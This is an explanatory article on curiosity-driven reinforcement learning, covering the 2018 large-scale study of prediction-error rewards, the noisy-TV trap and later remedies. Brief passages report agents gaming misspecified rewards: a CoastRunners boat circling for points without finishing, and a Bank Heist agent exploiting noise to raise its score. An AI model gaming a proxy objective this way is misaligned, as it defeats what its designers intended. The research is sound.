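# The Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning and the Noisy-TV Problem

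## How an agent can be rewarded for what it fails to predict

In curiosity-driven learning, a machine-learning program explores its surroundings because it is rewarded for encountering things it cannot yet predict. Researchers at OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Edinburgh ran the first large test of the method, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They trained programs in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, without giving them the games' scores, and many learned to play anyway. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the program a button that changed it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically. This weakness is called the noisy-TV problem. Some members of the team soon proposed a different reward, Random Network Distillation, and tested it on the Atari game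 Montezuma's Revenge.

### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

All of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each time step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, which in a video game is the picture on the screen, and picks an action aₜ, such as a push of the joystick. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward rₜ. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In the systems discussed here the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and training adjusts the network so as to make the discounted return as large as possible on average:

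rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes near rewards count more than distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 350 steps away counts for about 3%.

An extrinsic reward is one that the environment supplies for the task, such as a game's score. To learn from it, the agent acts partly at random, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that tended to come before reward. This works well when rewards arrive every few seconds. When they are sparse, the agent may never reach the first one, and then the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If reaching a goal takes one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each move, random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts.

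Reaching the goal by chance is easier in real mazes, where many routes lead to it, but it still quickly becomes unlikely as the distance grows. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tested this in VizDoom, a research platform built on the 3-D shooter Doom. In a nine-room map, the agent earned +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. When attempts began at any of 17 places across the map, some of them close to the vest, a standard algorithm called A3C reached it by chance often enough to learn. When every attempt began in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, A3C scored 0%.

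The obvious remedy is a dense reward, which rewards the agent for partial progress, but someone has to design one for each environment, and Burda and colleagues call this "a notoriously challenging engineering problem". The design takes work, and a plausible reward can still be wrong. An agent rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the vest may settle in a dead end separated from the vest by a wall. A reward is misspecified when behaviour its designer did not want can maximise it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a well-known case in 2016. They had trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there indefinitely, and outscored human players by about 20% on average without finishing the race.

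An intrinsic reward takes another route around sparsity. The agent computes it for itself from its own experience, whatever the task, so it can arrive at every step in any environment. The training algorithm stays the same and only the number it maximises changes. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

rₜ = rₜᵉ + βrₜⁱ

where rₜᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rₜⁱ the intrinsic one, and β a weight that somebody still has to choose. Most earlier work used the intrinsic term as a supplement, to carry the agent from one rare extrinsic reward to the next. The 2018 study mostly dropped the extrinsic term altogether.

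### The curiosity reward

The intrinsic reward in that study is the agent's error in predicting the result of its own action. Computing it takes two networks besides the policy. The first is an encoder, which turns an observation x into a shorter list of numbers φ(x), its features. (Pixels themselves can serve as features, but they are many and mostly irrelevant, and the study compared four choices.) The second network is the forward model f. It takes the current observation and the action the agent has chosen, and outputs a guess at the features of the next observation. The agent then acts, the next observation arrives, and the encoder computes its actual features. The reward is the squared distance between guess and outcome:

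rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries inside them. The exponent cancels the square root, so the reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. With two features, suppose the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the outcome is (0, 1). The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, their squares are 0.04 and 0.01, and the agent receives a reward of 0.05.

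Burda and colleagues start from a more general quantity, the surprisal, −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), where p is the probability density that the model assigned beforehand to what then happened. An outcome the model thought likely has a low surprisal and an unlikely one a high surprisal. The squared error is a special case. Let the model's prediction be a Gaussian, a bell curve, centred on f(xₜ, aₜ) with the same fixed variance σ² in each of d feature dimensions. Taking the negative logarithm of its density gives

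−log p = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

Since σ² never changes, the second term is a constant and the first is the squared error times a fixed number. In the example above, setting σ² = ½ makes that number 1 and the constant log π, about 1.145. The surprisal is then 1.195, compared with 1.145 for a perfect prediction, so the difference is again 0.05. Rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount at every step, does not change the ranking of policies, provided the agent cannot lengthen or shorten its run.

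The forward model trains on the same transitions the agent is rewarded for, so its predictions improve each time the agent repeats an action in a familiar place. After more visits, its prediction might change from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.98), reducing the reward from 0.05 to 0.0029. The reward is still at its old level in a corridor the agent has rarely entered, so the policy shifts towards the corridor until the model has learned to predict that too. The agent keeps exploring because the policy is trained to increase the prediction error while the model is trained to reduce it.

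A fading reward can also leave the agent with no incentive to explore. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to the third level. Without further training, the policy covered an average distance of 319 in the game's units. After 1.5 million more training iterations on the third level, again with curiosity alone, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass. Once everything before the obstacle became predictable, the agent received almost no reward and its policy deteriorated.

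Whether the reward fades depends on where the prediction error comes from. More experience would remove learnable error, or epistemic uncertainty, but irreducible error, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains because the outcome is random. Suppose a fair coin sets a feature to 0 or 1. A model that predicts 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.41. Training can bring the prediction to 0.5, which removes 0.16 of that error, but the other 0.25 remains on every flip. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for surprisal. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, expected surprisal is the sum of the information the observation gives about how the environment works and the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the environment completely. The curiosity reward counts both parts equally, so an agent watching the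 television in the maze keeps receiving reward for randomness it can't learn to predict.

Visit-count bonuses, the main alternative to curiosity among intrinsic rewards, reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, whether or not it could predict what happened there. They require a way to tell when two observations count as the same state, which is hard to build for images, whereas curiosity requires a model that predicts the effects of actions.

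### From two papers in 1991 to the agent of 2017

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed the error reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) and criticised it almost immediately. A controller, the counterpart of today's policy, was rewarded whenever reality differed from the prediction of a "world model", the counterpart of the forward model. The boredom in the title is the fading described above. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber wrote that the scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a high error meant the predictor was about to improve.

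The second paper, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), drops that assumption. It points out that in a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reinforcement even though the world model cannot improve. Schmidhuber therefore rewards the controller for learning progress, the fall in prediction error as the model trains. In the coin example, a model that has settled at 0.5 barely changes after one more flip, so the flip earns almost no reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

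Schmidhuber measured learning progress with an extra network, a "confidence module" that learned to estimate how reliable the world model's prediction would be in a given situation. The controller's reward was the change in that estimate after each round of training. He tested the system in a small artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent gathered its data by random search. Random search was the only baseline, so the experiment did not compare learning progress with the error reward it was meant to replace.

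These two papers are best identified by title because their citation labels vary. Elmoznino and colleagues label *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* "1991a" and the boredom paper "1991b", while Bhaskara and Wang (2026) reverse the labels in *Curiosity-Critic*.

The work that led to the 2018 study returned to rewarding prediction error, although learning progress seems the better signal in theory. Pathak and colleagues, whose agents worked from images and used far larger networks than Schmidhuber's, wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They therefore kept the error reward and changed what the forward model had to predict.

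Pathak and colleagues gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will keep getting the leaves wrong, so the agent will keep watching them, although they have no bearing on anything it does. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle. They therefore trained an encoder to produce inverse dynamics features, which are used to predict the action taken between two successive observations. Leaf positions don't help with this prediction, so the encoder does not need to record them. A forward model then predicted the next features from the current features and the action, and the agent's reward was the squared prediction error times a constant.

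In the VizDoom setting where A3C alone scored 0%, adding the curiosity reward raised its score to 100%. Starting from a room 350 steps away, the agent with this reward still got a perfect score in 66% of runs, while plain A3C and a version that predicted raw pixels failed every time. The 66% is a rough figure because each algorithm had only three runs. The main result is more convincing because the researchers also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest. The reward evidently had to track prediction error, not just stir up the agent's behaviour.

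In another test, white noise filled 40% of the agent's view. The agent with inverse dynamics features still solved the task from 270 steps away, while the pixel-predicting version, which had solved it without the noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that the features filter out randomness the agent does not cause. However, the noise was present whatever the agent did, so the test did not show what happens when the agent's own actions trigger the randomness.

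Before the 2018 study, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with no extrinsic reward. In VizDoom it learned to walk along corridors and between rooms, and it often reached the rooms farthest from its start. In Super Mario Bros. it got through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies on the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying confined the agent to the opening stretch of the level, which it could already predict, so it had to stay alive to reach anything new. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. An agent that falls in never sees the other side, and a reward for prediction error cannot draw it towards a place it has never observed.

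Three of the four authors, Deepak Pathak, Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell, also worked on the 2018 study. It used the same reward, replaced A3C with PPO, a steadier training algorithm, and expanded the tests from two games to 54 environments.

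## The 54-environment study: what agents learned without a score

Burda and colleagues tested agents on 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent moves both paddles, two tasks in the physics simulator Roboschool, and two mazes made with the Unity game engine. One Roboschool task has an ant-like robot with eight joints, and the other has a paddle and two balls to hit. The mazes are identical except that one contains the television. In both mazes the agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal, so the results with no extrinsic reward come from the other 52 environments.

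The agent saw only pictures, which the researchers converted to grey and shrank to 84 × 84 pixels. It received the last four at once, so it could tell which way things were moving. The agent trained with PPO, usually on 128 parallel copies of an environment, which made learning much more stable. Most results average three runs with different random seeds. The researchers divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted return varied, to keep the reward's scale steady. They recorded the game's score only to measure how well the agent had learned to play.

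### The end-of-episode signal

Reinforcement-learning environments normally signal when a game ends, and the agent counts no reward beyond that point. This can give the agent much of the information it would have got from the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and loses a life by missing it. An agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive and 0 on death learns to keep hitting the ball, and it scores well without any curiosity. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is about 100 for as long as it can survive and 0 once the game is over. The curiosity reward is never negative, so it would also act partly as a survival bonus. A reward that was always negative would push the agent to end the game as fast as possible.

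Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. When the agent dies, a new game begins, and the return includes rewards from that game too. Suppose the agent's expected return is 40 from its current position and 10 from the opening screen. Dying would lose it all 40 with the signal, but only about 30 without it. If the agent were in a dull position worth only 5, dying without the signal would increase its expected return.

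The agents were rewarded only for prediction error, but they mostly learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, this also raised their scores. Each brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated and less familiar, while losing the last life restores the full wall, so an agent that maximises prediction error keeps the ball in play.

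### Four ways to represent the screen

Burda and colleagues wanted the forward model to predict features that are compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features have few dimensions and leave out irrelevant information. Sufficient features keep everything important, because the agent gets no reward for exploring what they omit. Stable features come from an encoder that does not change during training. The reward already drifts as the forward model learns, and a changing encoder adds to the drift.

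| Feature space | Encoder | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features (RF) | A network left at its random starting weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics features (IDF) | A network that learns to infer the agent's action | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | A network that learns to compress the picture so that another network can rebuild it | Yes | Yes | No |

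No feature space in the table clearly meets all three criteria. A VAE keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, which may include noise. IDF can miss things the agent does not immediately affect, even if they matter later.

The researchers compared all four on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Pixels did badly in every game. An 84 × 84 picture has 7,056 values, compared with 512 features from the encoders, and errors on small, irrelevant details can outweigh the rest. The VAE did no better than RF or IDF and was somewhat unstable, so the researchers tested only RF and IDF on the full set of 48 Atari games.

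Across the 48 games, the IDF agent outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of them, and the RF agent did so in 70%. (The appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Random play is easy to beat, and these percentages do not show by how much the agents beat it, though in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. IDF beat RF in 55% of the games, or about 26, which is close to the 24 expected by chance and gives little reason to prefer IDF.

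An untrained network can work as the encoder because its output still depends on the picture. When the ball moves, the features change, and the forward model can learn how they change whether or not they mean anything to a person. Freezing the network also helps, because an encoder that is still learning keeps changing its features for a familiar screen. The forward model's error can then rise again on a transition it had already learned, and the agent earns a reward although it has found nothing new.

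Burda and colleagues attribute the success of random features (RF) to this stability and to the simplicity of Atari's images, which lets RF preserve enough information. They did not separate the two causes. Training an IDF encoder and then freezing it would help separate them, but they point out that suitable training images are hard to collect because an agent acting at random mostly sees the area around the start.

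RF and IDF differed more clearly when the agent moved to a new level. The researchers trained agents on Level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity alone, continued the training on another level, and compared them with agents trained on that second level from scratch. On Level 1-2, which the researchers describe as sharing the daytime colours of 1-1, the earlier training helped a good deal with both kinds of feature. On Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, earlier training with IDF still helped, though less, while earlier training with RF did not.

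One possible reason is that a change of colours alters the input to every random feature at once, while learning to infer actions favours features that ignore the background. But the result comes from a single pair of levels, and 1-3 differs from 1-2 in more than its colours. Burda and colleagues say the finding needs checking "across a large variety of environments".

### What the agents did

Super Mario Bros. also produced the most impressive play. The curiosity-only agent of 2017 never got past a pit in the first level. With PPO and about 100 times as much training, the new agent passed several levels. When the researchers raised the number of parallel copies from 128 to 2,048, it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They compared the runs by number of network updates, and each update with 2,048 copies uses 16 times as much play. The comparison shows that better optimisation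 can take a curious agent much further, but not that the larger run learned more from each frame.

In the Roboschool juggling task, the agent learned to intercept and strike the balls, and the number of bounces grew. The ant robot developed a movement resembling walking. This was harder to measure because the usual reward is based on progress along a track, which a curious agent has no reason to follow.

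In two-player Pong, one agent controlled both sides, so every point counted both for and against it, and the researchers measured game length instead of score. Rallies grew until they passed a limit in the Atari emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. This failure caused the last sharp jump in the game-length curve, but the steady growth before it reflects better play.

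Against Pong's built-in opponent, the agent kept the ball in play even though that was no longer the point of the game. Its games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. OpenAI also reported, in a blog post about the work, that the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win. This makes sense because a change in the score is rewarded only if it is visible on the screen and hard to predict, and even then losing a point can be as rewarding as winning one.

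In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained on the score. After a strike, the scoreboard flashes in a way that is hard to predict, and OpenAI thinks the flashing attracted the agent. If so, a game that flashed its scoreboard after a miss could have taught the agent to miss. Training an agent on a version without the flashing would test this explanation. The comparison somewhat favours curiosity because the other agents learned from clipped scores. Clipping, a common step in Atari training, cuts every reward to at most 1, so a large gain may be worth no more to the agent than a small one.

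In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest this could be because the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores badly.

### Do game designers already reward novelty?

Burda and colleagues had not expected curiosity to align with the score in so many games. They suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a series of new experiences, so seeking novelty tends to earn points. Super Mario Bros. fits this explanation well, since advancing through a level is both the aim of the game and the way to see new places. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results. They did not first rate the games by how much novelty they reward and then check whether the ratings predicted the scores.

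Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) studied three Atari games more closely in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They trained agents for 100 million frames per game, some with the score, some with the curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues had introduced, and some with both. The table gives the average score per time step over all of training.

| Game | Random play | Curiosity only | Score only | Score and curiosity |
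|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.130 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.764 | 1.738 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 1.062 |

In Breakout, agents trained only on curiosity scored higher than agents trained on the game's score. In the submarine game Seaquest, they barely beat random play, and in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and require long planning, they scored no points. People designed all three games, so human design alone doesn't explain why curiosity works in some games and not others.

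However, the same experiment offers some support for the designer explanation. Matusch and colleagues measured each agent's similarity to human players by how much the screens they visited overlapped. Across 26 pairings of an agent with a game, including some in Minecraft, they also measured how varied and evenly spread each agent's screens were. This variety had a correlation of 0.89 with human similarity, where 1 is a perfect correlation, while the score had a correlation of 0.67. Variety and the score had a correlation of 0.54 with each other. So agents that see many different screens tend to go where people go, and the score is a less reliable guide to that behaviour. The set of human recordings was fairly small, and Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions the players had received, which could have affected how much they explored.

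The explanation also has limits in more complex games. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, accept that curiosity can replace the score in Atari, but write that Game Boy titles such as Pokémon Red and The Legend of Zelda "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone". Their agents earned a reward for screens unlike those they had already seen, and often settled on one route to a single high-reward event, such as entering a new map. This may be partly because the researchers cleared the record of past screens at the start of every episode, so the same event earned a reward again each time, whereas the forward model in the 2018 study kept what it had learned.

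The match may also depend on how unpredictable the environment is. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that seeking surprise works best in low-entropy environments, where events are mostly predictable, and that avoiding it works best in high-entropy ones. In a game that constantly produces disorder on its own, a player may do well by limiting it, and a curiosity reward would then favour the wrong behaviour.

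A score well above random play is therefore good evidence that an agent has learned something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it has not. Burda and colleagues call the score "just a proxy for pure exploration", but it has remained a standard measure. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) rewards agents for how much an observation changes the model's beliefs, and compares their game scores with those of RF, IDF and VAE agents. The new method had the best average final score in five of nine games, including Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a higher score plausibly means that the agent reached more unusual patterns of bricks. In Pong, it is a doubtful sign of better exploration, since the agents in the 2018 study learned to sustain long rallies while their score stayed flat.

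### Adding curiosity to a sparse score

Burda and colleagues also ran a small test of curiosity as a supplement to the score in five Atari games where points are rare. They restored the end-of-episode signal and added 0.01 times the curiosity reward to the score, without tuning that weight. After 100 million frames, the average score over three runs was higher with the bonus in four of the five games. It rose from 999 to 1,165 in Gravitar and from 1,783 to 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent explored 10 rooms in one run. In Private Eye it fell from 5,020 to 3,037.

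The gains in four of the five games are less solid than they look. In Venture the average rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error that was also 416. Since there were three runs and no negative scores, one run must have scored about 1,250 and the other two 0. The gain in Gravitar is smaller than the standard error of the score-only average. In their appendix, Burda and colleagues see no "large difference" between the two settings and suggest that the weight needed tuning.

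A later comparison across Atari games gives little reason to think that tuning would have been enough. Researchers usually tune exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which may make agents explore too much in easier games. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) tuned them on the benchmark's original training games instead, but across the Atari games the bonuses still did no better than epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some fraction of the time.

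## The television in the maze: when randomness pays more than learning

The curiosity reward counts irreducible error as well as learnable error. Burda and colleagues point out that in a random environment, the expected reward equals the entropy of the next outcome even when the forward model is perfect, so the agent will seek out the transitions with the most entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome under its true probabilities, which is one bit for a fair coin. If the reward is squared error instead, the remaining error is the variance, such as the 0.25 in the earlier coin example.

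Suppose an agent receives a reward of 4 on its first step in a new room, then 2, 1, 0.5 and so on as its model learns the room, for a total of 8. A nearby television has one feature that jumps at random between +1 and −1. The best prediction is 0 and the squared error is always 1, so the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends watching. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for watching the television forever and just under 8 for exploring the room.

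The agent can do slightly better by collecting the room's first few rewards and then going back to the television. Even an endless supply of new rooms may not make it leave the television for good. If each room takes ten uneventful steps to reach and the agent stays for three, it earns 7 in 13 steps, or about 0.54 per step. If the rooms were only three steps apart, it would earn about 1.17 per step, and exploring would be the better choice. The reward also depends on the size of the jumps. A feature that switches at random between +2 and −2 still has an entropy of one bit, but it earns the agent 4 per step.

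True randomness isn't necessary. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Here the noise is the randomness of the outcome, the bias is the error the model makes on average over possible training data, and the variance of the model's predictions is the error that comes from having seen only some of the data. A curious agent should look for high variance, since more experience reduces it, but the agent observes only the total error. A network too simple to represent a regular pattern has a bias that never goes away. Partial observability has a similar effect. The order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but an agent that sees only the backs of the cards can't predict the next one. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm,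 a limited model or partial observability can each cause the same problem as real noise.

Making the agent more patient does not help either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved this for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns a display off. Play mode does not reveal this, but it keeps the display on, showing random colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The first observation gives two bits of expected surprisal in either mode. After that, every second observation comes from the display and gives one bit in play mode and none in inspection mode. At every discount factor between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises expected surprisal therefore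 chooses play, while an agent rewarded for information gain, the change in its beliefs about the alarm, chooses inspection. These are the best possible policies for each reward, so better training would not remove the surprisal-maximising agent's attraction to the display.

### The maze with and without the television

Burda and colleagues did not encounter this trap in their game experiments, so they built one in a nine-room Unity maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Trained on that reward alone, PPO did not find the goal in any trial. With an added curiosity reward based on either random features (RF) or inverse dynamics features (IDF), the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

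The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of feature, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. One plausible reason is that these agents still had an extrinsic reward. If an agent wandered away from the television and happened to reach the goal, that reward gave it a reason to return, which an agent driven only by curiosity would lack.

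The argument predicts the slowdown, but adding the television also gave the agent an extra action. Testing a button that always brought up the same picture would have shown how much of the delay came from having one more useless action to try. The extra action alone seems unlikely to explain a drastic slowdown in a maze with only four other actions.

IDF did no better than RF here, although they had filtered out white noise in the 2017 Doom test. The agent did not cause that noise, but with a remote control, a change of channel between two observations means that the agent probably pressed the button, so the television helps the encoder infer the action. Because the encoder processes each observation separately, it can detect a change of channel only if the features of each picture carry some information about which channel is on. The forward model cannot predict those features, because the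 next channel is random. RF never had IDF's protection against noise the agent does not cause, because a random network keeps or drops details regardless of what the agent controls.

Burda and colleagues did not notice a trap in their games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The banks move when the player leaves a maze at the side of the screen and comes back. An agent rewarded only by IDF curiosity learned to go in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

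This also raised its score, because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car. As the score climbed, the agent covered much less of the maze. A version designed to ignore noise covered more but scored poorly. Anyone judging exploration by the score would have preferred the trapped agent, and a trap like this could easily go unnoticed in a study of 48 games.

### Taking the noise out of the reward

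Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to fix the problem by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Their forward model has two outputs for each feature: a prediction ŷ and a variance σ̂², which says how far off the prediction is likely to be. In its simplest form, the model trains to minimise

½(y − ŷ)²/σ̂² + ½ log σ̂²

where y is the actual outcome. A large σ̂² reduces the first term but increases the second, so the lowest loss comes from setting σ̂² to the average squared error. The agent's reward is then

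(y − ŷ)² − ησ̂²

averaged over the features, with η a weight the researchers choose. On the ±1 television, the model learns ŷ = 0 and σ̂² = 1, and with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action had no use except to fill about half of the next observation with random values. With this action available, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states, while the new agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The new agent, which predicted pixels, then did better than both a plain pixel-predicting agent and one using IDF. Without the photographs, IDF did better than either pixel method, so the new agent's resistance to randomness did not make up for its weaker features.

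The subtraction depends on σ̂² measuring only noise, and the loss does not guarantee that. If the model raises σ̂² in a new room before it has learned to predict it, it will subtract error the agent could have learned from. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the separation of noise from learnable error may be imperfect, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a curious agent is supposed to seek.

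A penalty could also keep the agent from reaching somewhere new if the way there leads past a source of noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) addresses this by removing the penalty when the states just ahead offer enough learnable uncertainty.

Ensemble disagreement avoids estimating the noise. The agent trains several forward models from different starting weights and earns a reward when their predictions differ. In a new room, the predictions differ because each model has generalised differently from limited data. On the ±1 television, all the models end up predicting 0, so the reward disappears even though every model is still wrong at each step. Using several models requires extra computing. *CIG* (2026) compared agents on three grid-world tasks. Adding a noisy television reduced the methods without an ensemble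 to almost no successes, while the two ensemble methods kept succeeding.

Hou and colleagues returned to learning progress, the reward Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991, and found a way to compute it for agents that learn from images. They update the forward model at intervals and train a second network to predict the error of its previous version. The reward is

rₜⁱ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

where oₜ is the current observation, g is the second network's estimate of the previous model's log error, and εₜ is the current model's actual log error. If the mean squared error in a room falls from 4 to 2, the reward is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. A fall from 2 to 1 earns the same amount. On the television the error is 1 before and after the update, so the agent earns nothing.

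Hou and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that keeping the old model and comparing the two errors on each transition can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. Using the old model's expected error avoids this.

They compared several rewards in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of the true observation. The table gives averages over five runs.

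| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity with IDF | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

IDF fell from nearly the best coverage in the quiet version to the worst in the noisy one. Learning progress lost the least, but in the quiet version it covered about 15 percentage points less than either IDF or the ensemble, so choosing it gives up some exploration for protection that may not be needed. Its 6-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, with a spread of ±14.6. Even an agent indifferent to noise would probably lose some coverage, because setting the extra control at random would leave it frozen about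 half the time.

The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues did badly here with or without noise, although it had succeeded in their own grid-world tests. The change of environment may be responsible, or the settings may have suited it less well.

Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a three-room 3-D maze with 2,176 states. Learning progress reached the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). In the quiet maze, a method that rewards distance in time from remembered states was slightly ahead, with 1,276 against about 1,269. Learning progress oddly covered more of the maze with a noisy wall than without one, which suggests that differences of a hundred states or so should not be taken too seriously.

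The results of rewarding learning progress also depend on how that progress is measured. In a half-random grid world, Bhaskara and Wang found that an agent rewarded for the improvement from a single update learned a worse model than an agent that moved at random.

Changing the features can also help, if the new features leave out the noise even when the agent triggers it. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) learn features by training a network to recognise which states follow one another within a run. Noise that is redrawn at every step doesn't help with this task, and their agent explored an environment with a noisy television just as well as one without the noise.

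### Do people watch the television?

Hou and colleagues drew on evidence that people follow learning progress, from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 382 people guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters had preferences that followed rules of increasing difficulty, and a fourth had random preferences. After some practice with each family, participants had 250 trials in which they could choose any family.

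Participants with no set goal spent 23.43% of their trials on the random family, close to the 25% expected from choosing evenly. Those told to learn about all four families and expect a test spent 36.92% of their trials there. That choice may have been rational, because nobody had told them the family was unlearnable and it was the one they kept getting wrong.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using recent accuracy and the recent change in accuracy, which is a measure of learning progress. For more than 70% of participants in each group, a model with both measures fitted better than a model with only one. People who mainly favoured families where their accuracy was low, the nearest equivalent to following a prediction-error reward, chose the random family more often than people who mainly followed progress. About 35% of the people who favoured low accuracy mastered all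 three learnable families, compared with 64% of those who followed progress. The researchers sorted people by their choices, so the difference does not prove that following progress caused the better learning.

Later studies also found that learning progress, alongside novelty, influences how people explore. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds preferred activities that were newer to them and offered more progress. Both studies used noisy but learnable patterns, so they provide little evidence about whether people would leave a source of pure noise.

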